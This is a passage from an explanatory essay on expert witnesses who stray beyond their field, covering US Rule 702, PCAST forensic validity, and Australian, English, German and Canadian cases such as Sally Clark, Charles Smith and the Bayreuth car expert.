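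Posner's rule seems right, and Wood seems right about the facts. Wood also offered a workable compromise: the party opposing the expert must first produce some evidence that the borrowed judgment is disputable, and the other side may then call the specialist who made it. Roy Meadow's evidence against Sally Clark would have suited this procedure, because he took his figure of 1 in 8,543 from other people's research and the jury never saw the warning printed with it.

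An Australian court made an error in handling the evidence of an expert who acknowledged its limits. Nawaf Hawchar, a stonemason, had silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, and sued his former employer. His lawyers asked Kenneth Basden, a chemist and engineer, whether the danger was foreseeable and what the employer could have done about it. Basden recommended a much better mask. To explain why, he estimated that the dust level near the cutting wheel would have been perhaps 500 or 1,000 times the legal limit. That limit was an average of 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre over a 40-hour week. He called his estimate "only a ballpark" and agreed that he could not give a figure for Hawchar's exposure.

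The trial judge calculated one anyway, as the High Court of Australia's *Dasreef Pty Limited v Hawchar* (2011) recounts. He assumed that the existing mask cut the dust by a factor of 50 and that Hawchar used the cutter for half an hour a day, or 2.5 hours a week:

Dust inside the mask: 1,000 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 4 mg per cubic metre

Average over the week: 4 × 2.5 ÷ 40 = 0.25 mg per cubic metre

This is above the limit of 0.2. But if the dust was only 500 times the limit, a figure Basden had also mentioned, the same calculation gives 0.125, and the employer would have complied. A rough figure was good enough for choosing a mask, but not for deciding whether the employer had broken the limit, because halving it changed the answer.

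The High Court of Australia held that the evidence was inadmissible for this purpose. Basden needed specialised knowledge that allowed him to measure or estimate the exposure, and he had to base his opinion on that knowledge. He had seen someone cut sandstone this way only once, and according to the court he gave no evidence that he had ever measured the dust. Hawchar kept his award of about A$131,000 because other, undisputed evidence showed that his exposure had been intense. The court also criticised the trial judge for questioning Basden's evidence in a voir dire but not ruling on it until the final judgment. With an early ruling, both sides would have known what the estimate could be used for.

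Australian judges still apply the case to experts who do not show their reasoning. In August 2025, the federal judge O'Callaghan (2025) excluded parts of several expert reports because the experts had not set out the grounds for their opinions.

### What the 2023 amendment changed

In 2000, the American rule-makers wrote the reliability test into Rule 702. An opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, which the expert must have applied reliably to the case. Many federal judges then enforced only part of this test. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, they treated a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as a question of weight for the jury. Judges who do that disregard most of *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*, since the experts in those cases failed on these points.

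The amendment took effect on 1 December 2023. The party calling an expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the opinion meets each requirement. The Supreme Court had adopted this standard for questions of admissibility in 1987, but it had not been in the text of the rule. The amendment also changed the last requirement, which had been that the expert "reliably applied" the method. Now the *opinion* must reflect a reliable application. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* quotes the drafting committee's explanation that an opinion must "stay within the bounds" of what the method can support. An examiner who compares two cartridge cases properly still breaks the rule by telling the jury that no other gun in the world could have made the marks.

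Mickus (2024) reviewed decisions from the first months after the amendment and found mixed results, with some judges still quoting the old cases that the committee had rejected. IADC's *Amended F.R.E. 702 One Year In*, a review by defence lawyers, warned courts to be suspicious of case law from before the amendment.

The appeal courts moved further in 2025. In *EcoFactor v. Google*, a patent case about smart thermostats, a jury had awarded about $20 million after EcoFactor's damages expert testified that earlier licensees had agreed to a particular royalty rate. The full Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patents, ordered a new trial on damages because the licences did not support that testimony. In August, in *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the exclusion of a doctor who blamed a man's leukaemia on the weedkiller Roundup without reliably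 ruling out obesity as the cause. The court also said there is no presumption in favour of admitting experts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) concluded that that summer's rulings had brought the appeal courts more into line with the amendment. The foundation is an advocacy group that had supported General Electric in *Joiner*, so it may be quick to see progress, but both decisions follow the new wording.

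By 2026 the rule-makers wanted to use the same remedy more widely. In May, the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) recommended publishing for comment an amendment that would write the "more likely than not" standard into the general rule on admissibility. The committee took no action for now on proposed Rule 707, which would apply similar reliability requirements to AI output offered as evidence without an expert.

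### A valid method in the hands of this examiner

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report on methods for deciding whether two patterns, such as fingerprints, bite marks, or the scratches a gun leaves on ammunition, have the same source. The report distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has **foundational validity** if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a known error rate low enough for the intended use. It has **validity as applied** if the examiner can use it reliably, did so in this case, and did not overstate the result.

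Blood alcohol evidence shows how a method can be reliable in general but not on the facts of a particular case. Police often test a driver some time after a crash, and an expert can estimate the earlier level because the body removes alcohol at a fairly steady rate. Suppose a driver measures 0.07% two hours after the crash and loses 0.015 points an hour. The level at the crash would have been 0.10%, above the usual American limit of 0.08%. But this assumes that the driver had absorbed all the alcohol by the time of the crash. If he had a drink just before driving, his level at the crash could have been below 0.07%. In *State v. Hayes* (2017), which the UNC School of Government cites, a North Carolina appeal court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted such a calculation, because the expert had not tied it closely enough to the facts of the case.

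PCAST thought that a method that relies on an examiner's judgment could be validated only by studies that give many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. It considered fingerprint comparison valid on the basis of two such studies, but calculated that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other. For firearms it found only one well-designed study, in which about 1 in 66 conclusive answers on samples from different guns was a false match. PCAST wanted at least one more study before it would call the method valid. So in 2016 the kitchen examiner's most routine opinion, that the cartridge case came from this pistol, would have failed PCAST's test. The Justice Department disputed the report. Larger studies since then have found false-match rates of about 1% or lower, although researchers disagree about how to count the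 many comparisons that examiners call inconclusive.

Such studies describe examiners in general. PCAST recommended proficiency tests, which also use samples with known answers, to assess the particular examiner who is testifying. Years of experience are a poor substitute, because examiners seldom find out whether they were right in a real case. The Dutch register's requirement of 90 comparison reports has the same weakness, and colleagues who review a report don't know the true answer either.

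A proficiency test also has to be hard enough and long enough. PCAST quoted the head of a leading test supplier as saying that forensic laboratories prefer easy tests. Even a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low error rate. If an examiner makes no mistakes in *n* comparisons, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 20 comparisons without a mistake, it could be about 14%, and it takes some 300 to lower that limit to 1%. PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners would not know when to take extra care.

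### How well do judges do this?

Justice Breyer wrote in *Joiner* that "judges are not scientists", but he thought they still had to screen expert testimony. He suggested that they get help, for instance by appointing their own independent experts.

They probably need it. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, chosen at random in proportion to the number in each state. Of the judges approached, 71% agreed to a telephone interview. The great majority approved of gatekeeping. But when asked what *Daubert*'s questions meant, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% of error rates. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance, the one *Daubert* question that lets a judge defer to the specialists.

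Explaining a concept over the telephone, without notice, is harder than applying it after lawyers for both sides have argued about it. An experiment that Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff published in 2000 came closer to the task judges actually face. They asked 144 Florida judges to read about a sexual harassment case in which the plaintiff wanted to call a psychologist to describe a study. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one with no control group, one with a confounding factor, or one whose staff knew what result to expect. The researchers also varied whether the study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

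Neither the flaws nor the peer review reliably affected whether the judges would admit the evidence. But only about 17% of the judges would have admitted it, and about 36 read each version of the study, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The results do suggest that these judges were strict without distinguishing sound studies from flawed ones, which would keep out good evidence along with bad.

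In practice, how strict courts are seems to depend on who offers the expert. In *Navigating Expert Reliability*, Michael Risinger (2000) reviewed published decisions from the years after *Daubert*. Companies and other defendants in civil cases won most of their challenges to the plaintiffs' experts. In criminal cases, federal appeal courts considered 67 challenges to prosecution experts. The prosecution won all but six, and the court reversed a conviction in only one of those six. Criminal defendants who appealed the exclusion of their own expert lost 44 times out of 54. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues (2002) examined 693 appeal decisions in criminal cases and found that courts admitted experts about as often after *Daubert* as before.

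Appealed cases are a skewed sample of rulings. If a judge excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits, the prosecution cannot appeal the acquittal, so some of the strictest rulings never reach an appeal court. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by selection alone, particularly since PCAST later found that several of the methods prosecutors relied on had been tested little.

Money is probably part of the reason. A chemical company can pay scientists to rebut a plaintiff's expert, while many criminal defendants have no expert. Habit may matter as much. The UNC School of Government tells North Carolina prosecutors that in well-established fields such as fingerprints and DNA, the usual questions about training and method should easily satisfy *Daubert*. That advice is sensible for busy lawyers, but it means judges look least closely at the methods they have admitted most often,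 even if no one has measured how often those methods fail.

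## What must experts do when a question falls outside their field?

A judge who screens an expert has to infer the limits of the expert's competence, which the expert may already know. English and German law therefore also require experts themselves to check whether a question is within their competence and to say so when it is not.

### The duty to speak up

In the criminal courts of England and Wales, rule 19.2 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires experts to give opinions that are objective, unbiased and within their "area or areas of expertise". They must define that area in their report and again when they testify. When testifying, they must also tell the court if the answer to a question would fall outside it. These duties override any obligation to the side that pays them. Under such a rule, Roy Meadow should have told the court at Sally Clark's trial that the chance of two cot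 deaths in one family was a question for a statistician.

That wording comes from the 2020 Rules. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025), in force since 6 October 2025, keep the rule's number and heading, and the official *A Guide to the Criminal Procedure Rules 2025* (2025) lists no substantive change to the rule.

Experts must also disclose anything they know of that might damage their credibility. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Expert Guidance on Disclosure, Unused Material and Case Management* gives examples such as criticism by a judge, an appeal that succeeded because of faults in the expert's evidence, and poor results in proficiency tests. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2025) has, since 18 November 2025, required experts to disclose past disciplinary findings, even resolved ones, and any material warning from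 a regulator. A problem in one case can therefore require disclosure in every later case. For people who testify for a living, this may well be a stronger incentive than any formal penalty.

The duty goes back to a shipping case. In April 1985 the *Ikarian Reefer* ran aground, and after a fire the crew abandoned her. The insurers refused to pay, alleging that people with a stake in the ship had arranged both events, according to Estates Gazette's *National Justice Compania Naviera SA v Prudential Assurance Co Ltd 'Ikarian Reefer'*. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had misunderstood their role and made the trial longer. In his 1993 judgment he listed experts' duties, including making clear when a question falls outside their expertise. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision on the facts but endorsed the list, according to the UK Register of Expert Witnesses' *The 'Cresswell'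 Principles of Expert Evidence* (2000). Today's court rules are widely accepted to follow the list, according to the Expert Witness Institute's page *Ikarian Reefer*.

Cresswell was writing about civil cases, but his principle was already six years old when Meadow testified. Experts still break it. In *Marshal v Javed*, a 2025 High Court case summarised by EWI, a forensic accountant's report mostly restated the documents in a more digestible form, and the one or two opinions in it were not about accountancy.

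### The car expert from Bayreuth

In Germany, where courts usually appoint the experts themselves, section 407a of the Code of Civil Procedure requires an expert to check at once whether the task falls within his field and whether he can finish it by the deadline without bringing in other experts. If the answer to either question is no, he must tell the court at once.

In spring 2020 the regional court in Bayreuth appointed an engineer to examine a two-year-old BMW saloon. The claimant complained of seven faults. The court wanted to know whether they existed, whether they or their causes were already present when he received the car, whether attempts to repair them had worked, and what it would take to fix them. It also asked the engineer to check that the job was within his field.

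The engineer accepted on 4 June, expecting to finish within the three months allowed and thinking the €5,000 advance would cover the work. Six weeks later the claimant's lawyer asked the court to remove him, arguing that the examination required brand-specific knowledge and special diagnostic equipment. The lawyer also objected to his plan to test the car during trips he had to make anyway. The engineer told the court only after this request that he could not usefully go further without BMW, the manufacturer, because only it had the necessary equipment.

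He kept the car for another three months. He and others drove it 5,300 kilometres, partly in the Czech Republic. He later admitted some of the trips might have been private, but said he had always been observing the car and had recorded its behaviour with cameras. In late October he gave up the job and sent the court an invoice and a short account of his activities. The court paid him €3,538.35 on the invoice. A second engineer drove the car 888 kilometres, answered all the questions and charged €2,231.60. The parties settled on the basis of the second engineer's report.

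In March 2022 the court set the first engineer's fee at zero and ordered him to repay the €3,538.35. The judge wrote in LG Bayreuth's *Wegfall des Vergütungsanspruchs des Sachverständigen wegen Verletzung der Prüfpflicht* (2022) that he had no doubt about the engineer's general qualifications, but that the duty to check covers equipment as well as knowledge. An expert must also skim the case file, because the wording of the questions often doesn't reveal how much work they involve, and must report any doubts to the court.

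The engineer replied that he first had to find out whether the faults existed, and would need the equipment only if they did. The judge thought it had been obvious from the start that he might need it. It didn't matter whether the engineer had overlooked the problem or noticed it and kept quiet, since even slight negligence was enough.

The engineer also argued that his successor had not used the special equipment. The judge considered this irrelevant, because the court had needed a second expert either way. The judge was probably right on the law, but the engineer's argument raises the possibility that he misjudged his limits twice, first by promising too much in June and then by giving up in October on questions he could have answered.

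He appealed and lost. The higher regional court, OLG Bamberg, held in *Keine Vergütung des gerichtlichen Sachverständigen* (2022) that he should have expected at least some of the faults to be real. An expert who breaches section 407a is paid only for usable work, and his incomplete report answered none of the court's questions. The law gave the judges no discretion to let him keep part of the money. They added, though the result didn't depend on it, that his private use of the car would have justified removing him for apparent bias. He had filled the tank the morning after he received the request for his removal, and he later billed the court for the fuel.

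German judges are reluctant to deny experts their fees. Three months earlier, the same court had said that exceptions to paying experts should be narrow, because the law obliges experts to accept appointments. That case, OLG Bamberg's *Vergütungsanspruch des gerichtlich beauftragten Sachverständigen bei krankheitsbedingtem Begutachtungsabbruch* (2022), concerned an expert who had stopped work because of illness. The Bayreuth engineer could have avoided the penalty with one sentence in his letter of 4 June.

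### Answering a question nobody asked

An expert can also go wrong by volunteering opinions on a subject they know well. In a dispute in Munich, a homeowners' association wanted to stop a municipality and its infrastructure company from modernising a transformer station inside the association's building. One question was whether the heavier equipment would endanger the building. The court put this question to an engineer publicly appointed as an expert in electricity supply and the energy industry.

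The new transformer weighed about 2,000 kilograms, and the old one about 1,300. After inspecting the room, the electrical engineer wrote that nobody needed to calculate whether the ceiling below could carry the load. The court disagreed, ordered another report, and told him to say if structural engineering was outside his field. He found a structural engineer, who could not confirm that the ceiling was strong enough but suggested resting the transformer on two steel beams. The electrical engineer adopted this suggestion in his own report and added several paragraphs on why transformer stations need renewal after 40 years and why it made sense to replace the switchgear at the same time.

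The association asked the court to remove the engineer for apparent bias. The regional court refused, but the appeal judges agreed with the association in OLG München's *Ablehnung des Sachverständigen wegen Überschreitung des Gutachtenauftrags* (2023). The court had asked only whether the planned work was dangerous. The engineer had also explained why modernisation was a good idea and how to make it safe, which gave the municipality arguments. A court-appointed expert should answer the question and leave the search for solutions to consultants hired by the parties. The judges said that going beyond the question does not always justify removal, but that in this case it looked partisan.

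The engineer's most dangerous opinion was arguably the one about the ceiling, which the court had asked for but he lacked the expertise to give. The judges removed him for bias because he also gave an opinion on modernising transformers, a subject he knew but had not been asked about. They said that a lack of expertise doesn't by itself make an expert biased. It can make a report worthless, but then the other side has to show that the report is wrong. After a removal for bias, a court may in principle no longer use the report at all, as the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, held later that year in *Ablehnung eines Sachverständigen und Anordnung der Begutachtung durch anderen Sachverständigen* (2023).

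The Munich judges also addressed how far an expert may rely on other people's expertise, a question that had divided the American judges in the *Dura* groundwater case. An expert may use assistants but must be able to take responsibility for their work. If someone else answers a substantial part of the question, the court should normally appoint that person as an expert too.

### Discipline, lawsuits and costs

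Experts can lose their careers, a harsher penalty than losing one fee. In 2005 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, found Meadow guilty of serious professional misconduct over his evidence against Clark and ordered his removal from the medical register.

Mr Justice Collins overturned that decision in February 2006. He held that expert witnesses were immune from disciplinary proceedings over their evidence unless the trial judge referred them to the regulator. He also thought Meadow had made a single mistake that many people make. According to Mondaq's *I´m an expert get me out of here*, it might be proper to criticise him for not disclosing his lack of expertise, but this was not serious professional misconduct.

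The GMC appealed, and in October 2006 all three Court of Appeal judges rejected the immunity (Gooderham, 2007, *Expert justice*). On misconduct they split two to one in Meadow's favour, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006). The majority gave weight to the fact that Meadow had acted honestly and had answered a question from counsel that nobody objected to. Sir Anthony Clarke, the senior judge, dissented. He gave more weight to the fact that Meadow had offered statistical evidence in a murder trial without telling anyone that he was not a statistician. Even if there had been serious misconduct, the court would not have struck him off, according to *Appeal of Professor Sir Roy Meadow against the GMC finding him guilty*, an article in a medical journal.

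British regulators can discipline doctors for what they say in court, but an honest doctor who strays outside his field once will probably keep his licence. That seems fair to the doctor, but it also means the heaviest penalty is unlikely to apply to the kind of straying that did the damage in Clark's trial.

Clients can also sue their experts. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), a psychologist had supported an injured motorcyclist's claim that he had post-traumatic stress disorder, but then signed a joint statement with the other side's expert saying that he did not, and that she had found him deceptive. She later said that the statement did not reflect her views and that she had felt under pressure to sign. The motorcyclist settled for much less than he had hoped and sued her for negligence. The UK Supreme Court decided by five to two that experts are not immune from such claims by their clients.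 Clark could not have used this ruling against Meadow, because he was a witness for the prosecution.

A client's right to sue gives experts a reason to refuse work they can't do competently. But it may also make an expert who has already accepted such work more reluctant to admit the problem in the witness box, with the client listening, even though the expert's duty to the court comes first.

English judges can also order experts to pay legal costs that they have caused. In *Phillips v Symes* (2004), a High Court judge confirmed this power where an expert has flagrantly and recklessly disregarded the duty to the court. The power is hard to use against experts for giving opinions outside their field. In 2021 a judge in Liverpool ordered a general dentist to pay about £50,000 for giving an opinion on treatment by a hospital's oral surgeons, which she thought was outside his expertise. The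 High Court overturned the order in 2023, finding that his conduct did not amount to flagrant and reckless disregard of his duty.

American experts also answer to their professional societies. In *Austin v. American Association of Neurological Surgeons* (2001), Donald Austin had testified for a patient whose throat nerve was permanently damaged during neck surgery. He told the jury that most neurosurgeons would agree that only a careless surgeon could cause this. Austin had performed only about thirty such operations, while the surgeon he testified against had performed hundreds. The association suspended him for six months. He sued, saying his income from testifying had fallen from about $220,000 a year to $77,000.

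Judge Posner, who later wrote the *Dura* decision, ruled for the association. Austin had mentioned his membership to the jury, which made him more credible, so the association had a legitimate interest in stopping members from using its name to support baseless claims. Neurosurgery was Austin's own field, but he had reported a professional consensus without good grounds, and other neurosurgeons were better placed than a jury to recognise that.

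Austin also complained that the association had disciplined only members who testified for patients. An innocent explanation is that doctors who get sued can complain to their own association, but patients are not members. Even so, neurosurgeons risk discipline mainly for testifying against other neurosurgeons.

### Do penalties drive good experts away?

In *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow*, the barristers Peacock and Foster (2006) disagreed about this after the Court of Appeal's decision. Foster thought it common knowledge that the GMC's case against Meadow had made paediatricians reluctant to testify about abused and dead children. Lord Justice Thorpe, one of the appeal judges, had confirmed this for the family courts. Foster argued that disciplinary proceedings frighten experts more than lawsuits do, because an insurer can pay damages but can't restore a reputation. He supported Collins's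 solution of letting the trial judge decide whether a complaint could proceed.

Peacock objected that immunity is supposed to let witnesses speak freely, so they have to know while they are speaking whether they have it. Under Collins's scheme they would find out only after the trial. He also thought the arguments for protecting witnesses from lawsuits don't apply to a regulator whose job is to protect patients. The Court of Appeal had reasoned similarly. According to the case summary *General Medical Council v Professor Sir Roy Meadow, Attorney General*, the regulator's proceedings are meant to protect the public from unfit doctors, not to punish past mistakes.

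There is little evidence on whether sanctions deter experts from testifying. In *Jones v Kaney*, Lord Phillips pointed out that barristers had lost their own immunity a decade earlier without any sign that they had become less willing to do their duty. In 2020, a working group did report a shortage of medical experts in the English family courts. The doctors it surveyed mentioned fear of criticism, but also low fees and badly organised proceedings, so it is unclear how much of the shortage is due to sanctions.

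Foster's concern is still reasonable for penalties that are rare and ruinous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor earns £2,000 for a report and runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a career worth £1 million. The expected loss is £1,000, or half the fee. If the doctor could lose only the fee, the expected loss would be £2. The larger risk is most likely to deter doctors who have busy practices and little need for the money, and courts would presumably prefer to keep them.

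The German fee rule looks better on this count. It costs the expert at most what he earned from the job, and he can avoid it by being candid at the outset. Nobody has to prove what he knew, only that a careful check would have revealed the problem. But losing €3,500 will not deter an expert with much more at stake in the case, such as repeat business from a client. That matters less in Germany, where the court chooses the expert, than it would in England or the United States.

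### Experts who do not notice

These duties and penalties work best on experts who know, or could easily find out, that a question is outside their field. The Bayreuth engineer only had to compare the questions with the equipment in his workshop. Meadow, an authority on cot deaths, would have had to notice that a question about them had become a question about probability. If he didn't notice, a duty to speak up would not have helped, however severe the penalty for breaking it.

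Psychologists have studied a related failure called overclaiming, in which people claim to know things they can't possibly know. In one experiment from the 2015 paper *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked participants to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with fifteen financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they said they were with the invented terms. The same pattern appeared in subjects such as biology, where people who considered themselves knowledgeable claimed to know about nonexistent "meta-toxins". It persisted when the researchers warned participants that some of the terms were not real.

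The researchers tested whether feeling expert causes overclaiming by giving some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard quiz or none. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable about geography and were more likely to claim familiarity with American towns that don't exist.

The participants were ordinary people and students, who risked nothing by claiming to recognise a word, whereas an expert under oath has more reason to be careful. The experiments also mainly measured the effect of feeling knowledgeable. In later work, the same researchers found that people who know more about a topic usually overclaim less. This is reassuring about experts in their own fields, but less so about experts just outside them, who may keep the confidence without the knowledge. An American expert often begins testimony by confirming a distinguished career to a friendly lawyer, which may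 have a similar effect to the easy quiz, though that is speculation.

If experts' feeling of knowing is unreliable, a rule that depends on it will miss many questions outside their field. A more concrete test helps. German experts must consider whether they can answer all of the court's written questions by a given date and without help, and they can do this at a desk with the file in front of them. An English expert in the witness box has a few seconds to judge a question that counsel has just thought of.

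In that situation, the more useful part of rule 19.2 is probably the requirement that experts define their field in the report, because the judge and the other side can then check each question against the definition, even if the witness doesn't. How much this helps depends on the definition's wording. If Meadow had defined his field as the diagnosis of illness and injury in children, the defence could have objected as soon as prosecution counsel asked about the odds of a second death. A definition such as "sudden infant death" would have been just as honest, but the question would have seemed to fall within it.

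## Who stops an expert who strays in the middle of testimony?

If a witness doesn't notice that a question lies outside their field, someone else in the courtroom has to. The lawyer asking the question can drop it, the opposing lawyer can object, and the judge can interrupt. In Ontario in the 1990s, all three often let the pathologist Charles Smith keep testifying outside his field.

### Charles Smith

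Smith began working full time at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children in 1981 and became Ontario's leading expert on suspicious child deaths. He had trained in the diseases of children, not in forensic pathology, the branch of medicine that examines deaths for the courts. In 1992 he became the first director of the hospital's forensic unit, a job no other pathologist there had the time and inclination to do. By his own estimate, he had worked on only 10 to 15 criminally suspicious cases by then, according to the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario's *Dr. Smith and the Practice of Pediatric Forensic Pathology* (2008).

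In 2005 Ontario's chief coroner ordered a review of 45 of Smith's cases. The reviewers questioned his conclusions in 20 of them, 13 of which had led to convictions, according to *From Schadenfreude to Contemplation* (2012), an article for forensic psychiatrists. William Mullins-Johnson had spent more than 12 years in prison after being convicted of murdering his four-year-old niece, Valin. The reviewers could not establish a cause of death and found no evidence of the sexual assault Smith had described. The province then set up a public inquiry under Stephen Goudge, an appeal judge, who made 169 recommendations in October 2008.

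Many of Smith's errors were bad pathology. But in *The Role of the Court*, a chapter of his report, Goudge also described four ways Smith had gone beyond his expertise.

Smith testified on subjects unrelated to pathology. He profiled the typical person who shakes a baby, covering sex, family status, motive and the time of day when the shaking was likely to happen, which he called "the poison hours".

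He also testified on subjects that a forensic pathologist would know but he did not. In 1997 he examined the body of Sharon, a seven-year-old girl, and concluded that someone had stabbed her 80 times with scissors, as CTV News' *Criminal cases in which Smith played a key role* recounts. The wounds were dog bites. At the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, Smith said his experience with children qualified him better than a forensically trained pathologist to assess a child's wounds. He also cited polar bear wounds he had examined on a trip to the Arctic, according to Kauth (2008), in *Examining the experts*. Prosecutors eventually withdrew the murder charge against Sharon's mother.

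Third, Smith based opinions about the cause of death on information that did not come from pathology. His testimony about a boy named Dustin seems to be an example. According to *Closing Argument of Dr. Charles Smith*, by his lawyers Ortved, Langford and colleagues, Smith said he knew of no credible explanation for the boy's head injury and therefore considered it non-accidental. That conclusion depended partly on what other people had said about the injury and whether Smith believed them.

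Finally, Smith speculated without evidence. His report on a boy called Paolo gave the cause of death as unascertained, but when the prosecutor asked what might have happened, Smith offered two possibilities. He conceded there were good reasons to doubt both.

A judge can see without medical training that a profile of people who shake babies isn't pathology. The problem was much harder to spot in Smith's opinion on Sharon's wounds, because pathologists normally do interpret wounds. Only someone who asked about his training would have realised that he lacked the expertise. Even a specialist in a more relevant field might not have helped, since the prosecution had already consulted a forensic dentist, who also ruled out a dog attack.

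### Why nobody stopped him

Goudge found that experts strayed mostly in oral testimony rather than written reports, and often because a lawyer invited them to. One reason is that writing gives an expert time to think about limits. A pathologist told the inquiry that experts who feel comfortable in court sometimes say things they wouldn't put on paper.

Smith also said it had never occurred to him that he could decline a question. If neither the judge nor a lawyer objected, he thought he had to answer. A doctor who often testified about child abuse told the inquiry much the same: "if I'm asked the question I'm going to answer the question".

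At one hearing a prosecutor held up a bloodstained T-shirt and asked Smith whether it had too much or too little blood on it. Smith replied that he was not an expert on bloodstains. The prosecutor said he understood, Smith promised to give his best answer anyway, and the prosecutor thanked him. Smith had told the court that the question was outside his field, as English experts must, but this made no difference because nobody acted on it.

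In their submission to the inquiry, Ortved and colleagues partly blamed the lawyers and judges. Prosecutors, they argued, used Smith as an all-purpose expert. In the case of Jenna, a toddler who died of abdominal injuries, Smith had told prosecutors to ask a paediatric surgeon how her injuries fitted with her behaviour in her last 24 hours, but they did so only after the preliminary hearing.

Defence lawyers sometimes let Smith stray on purpose. John Struthers told the inquiry that he did this at a preliminary hearing, though he might have acted differently at a trial. A pathologist advising another defence team recommended the same approach, because the more Smith said at the hearing, the more vulnerable he would be later. The tactic makes some sense at a preliminary hearing, where there is no jury.

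But it could backfire, as it probably did for Jenna's mother, Brenda Waudby. On the day she died, Jenna had been with her mother until 5 p.m. and then with a babysitter. Waudby's lawyer asked Smith whether a child who had played happily in the afternoon had probably been injured later. Smith had wanted a surgeon to answer that question, and a plain yes would have pointed to the babysitter. Smith said it was possible, but added that after such an injury a child can seem normal for a "honeymoon period." The judge sent Waudby to trial for murder. Prosecutors withdrew the charge after other doctors disagreed with Smith about the timing, and years later the babysitter pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

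Judges rarely stepped in. Smith's lawyers found one good example, at the preliminary hearing in Dustin's case. When the profile of a baby shaker came up, Smith remarked that some judges allowed it and some didn't. Justice Hunter replied, "I'm one of the ones that don't." He accepted that the profile might be well founded, but it was outside the field Smith had claimed.

Smith's lawyers were paid to defend him, and their argument can't excuse a witness who told a court that he was better qualified than the specialists. He also did more than passively answer questions, since he believed his role was to "make a case look good" for the prosecution, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Forensic Evidence and Expert Testimony*. In 2011 Ontario's medical regulator found him incompetent and guilty of professional misconduct. Still, the transcripts support his lawyers' account of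 the courtroom, and Goudge wanted judges to do far more.

### The judge's duty to interrupt

In Recommendation 129, Goudge said that a court should clearly define a scientific witness's subject and "vigorously confine the witness's testimony to it". Patrick LeSage, a former chief justice of Ontario's Superior Court, had told the inquiry that judges should rule on exactly which opinions the witness may give, "and you glare at them a bit as well". He said that if the witness strays, even a judge who dislikes intervening has an absolute obligation to "stop the person immediately in their tracks". He thought it was all the better if the jury saw it. Others at the same meeting agreed that a judge should step in even when the opposing lawyer says nothing.

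As Smith's cases show, the prosecutor wants the answer, and the defence may have reasons to let the witness talk. Only the judge has no case to win. An interruption can spoil a legitimate defence tactic, but at a jury trial the judge can send the jurors out and ask both lawyers what they want before ruling.

Fifteen years earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada was much more relaxed in *R. v. Marquard*. Debra Marquard's granddaughter, aged three and a half, had burns on her face. The girl said her grandmother had put her on the stove, but Marquard said the child had been playing with a lighter. Two doctors whom the trial court had not qualified as experts on burns testified that a hot surface, not a flame, had caused the burns. The defence didn't object, and the trial judge told jurors to weigh this testimony along with the other evidence.

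The Supreme Court held that it would be "overly technical" to reject an opinion merely because it went beyond the field in which the trial court had qualified the witness. It thought the doctors knew about burns and the prosecution had described their expertise too narrowly. Marquard got a new trial for other reasons. One expert had said that the girl's calm behaviour suggested long-term abuse, which was not an issue in the case, and another had indicated that she believed the child.

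This makes sense on appeal. If the doctors were experts on burns, a new trial would only have produced the same opinions, with their qualifications set out more fully. But the appeal judges had to assess the doctors' expertise from a trial at which nobody had properly asked about it. Goudge noted that one of them was not a burns specialist, and thought a precise definition of expertise at the outset would have avoided many of the problems. Under *Marquard*, prosecutors also have little reason to define an expert's field carefully, since a vague or incomplete definition usually won't hurt their case if the defence doesn't object.

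Canadian courts have since tried to combine the two approaches. In *R. v. Shafia* (2016), reproduced in the blog post *Le cadre d’analyse pour déterminer l’admissibilité d’une preuve d’expert comporte deux étapes* (2025), Ontario's Court of Appeal said that trial judges have a continuing duty to keep experts within their fields, though in practice the opposing lawyer is responsible for objecting. The judge should strike the opinion if the witness has no expertise in the new area, but can let it stand if the witness has the expertise and the lawyers merely failed to establish it.

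The Supreme Court had already insisted in *R. v. Sekhon*, excerpted in *Expert evidence* (2014), that the trial judge must keep an expert within bounds throughout the testimony. A ruling at the start is not enough, even when the judge sits without a jury. The Court quoted an earlier remark that overreaching by experts is probably the most common reason for reversals on appeal.

Sekhon had driven a truck into Canada with drugs hidden inside, and said that he was doing a friend a favour and knew nothing about the drugs. According to Canadian Lawyer, a police officer testified that in all his years of service he had never met a "blind courier", one who didn't know about the cargo. The officer could have recognised a blind courier only by believing that courier's denial, so his experience showed very little. The Supreme Court agreed that the trial judge should not have relied on this evidence,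 but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

### From an objection to a new trial

The firearms examiner in the kitchen shooting may say whether the pistol fired the bullet, but not whether the bullet killed the man. If the prosecutor asks, "And that's what killed him?", the simplest remedy is for the defense to object before the examiner answers. If the judge sustains the objection, the jury never hears the opinion.

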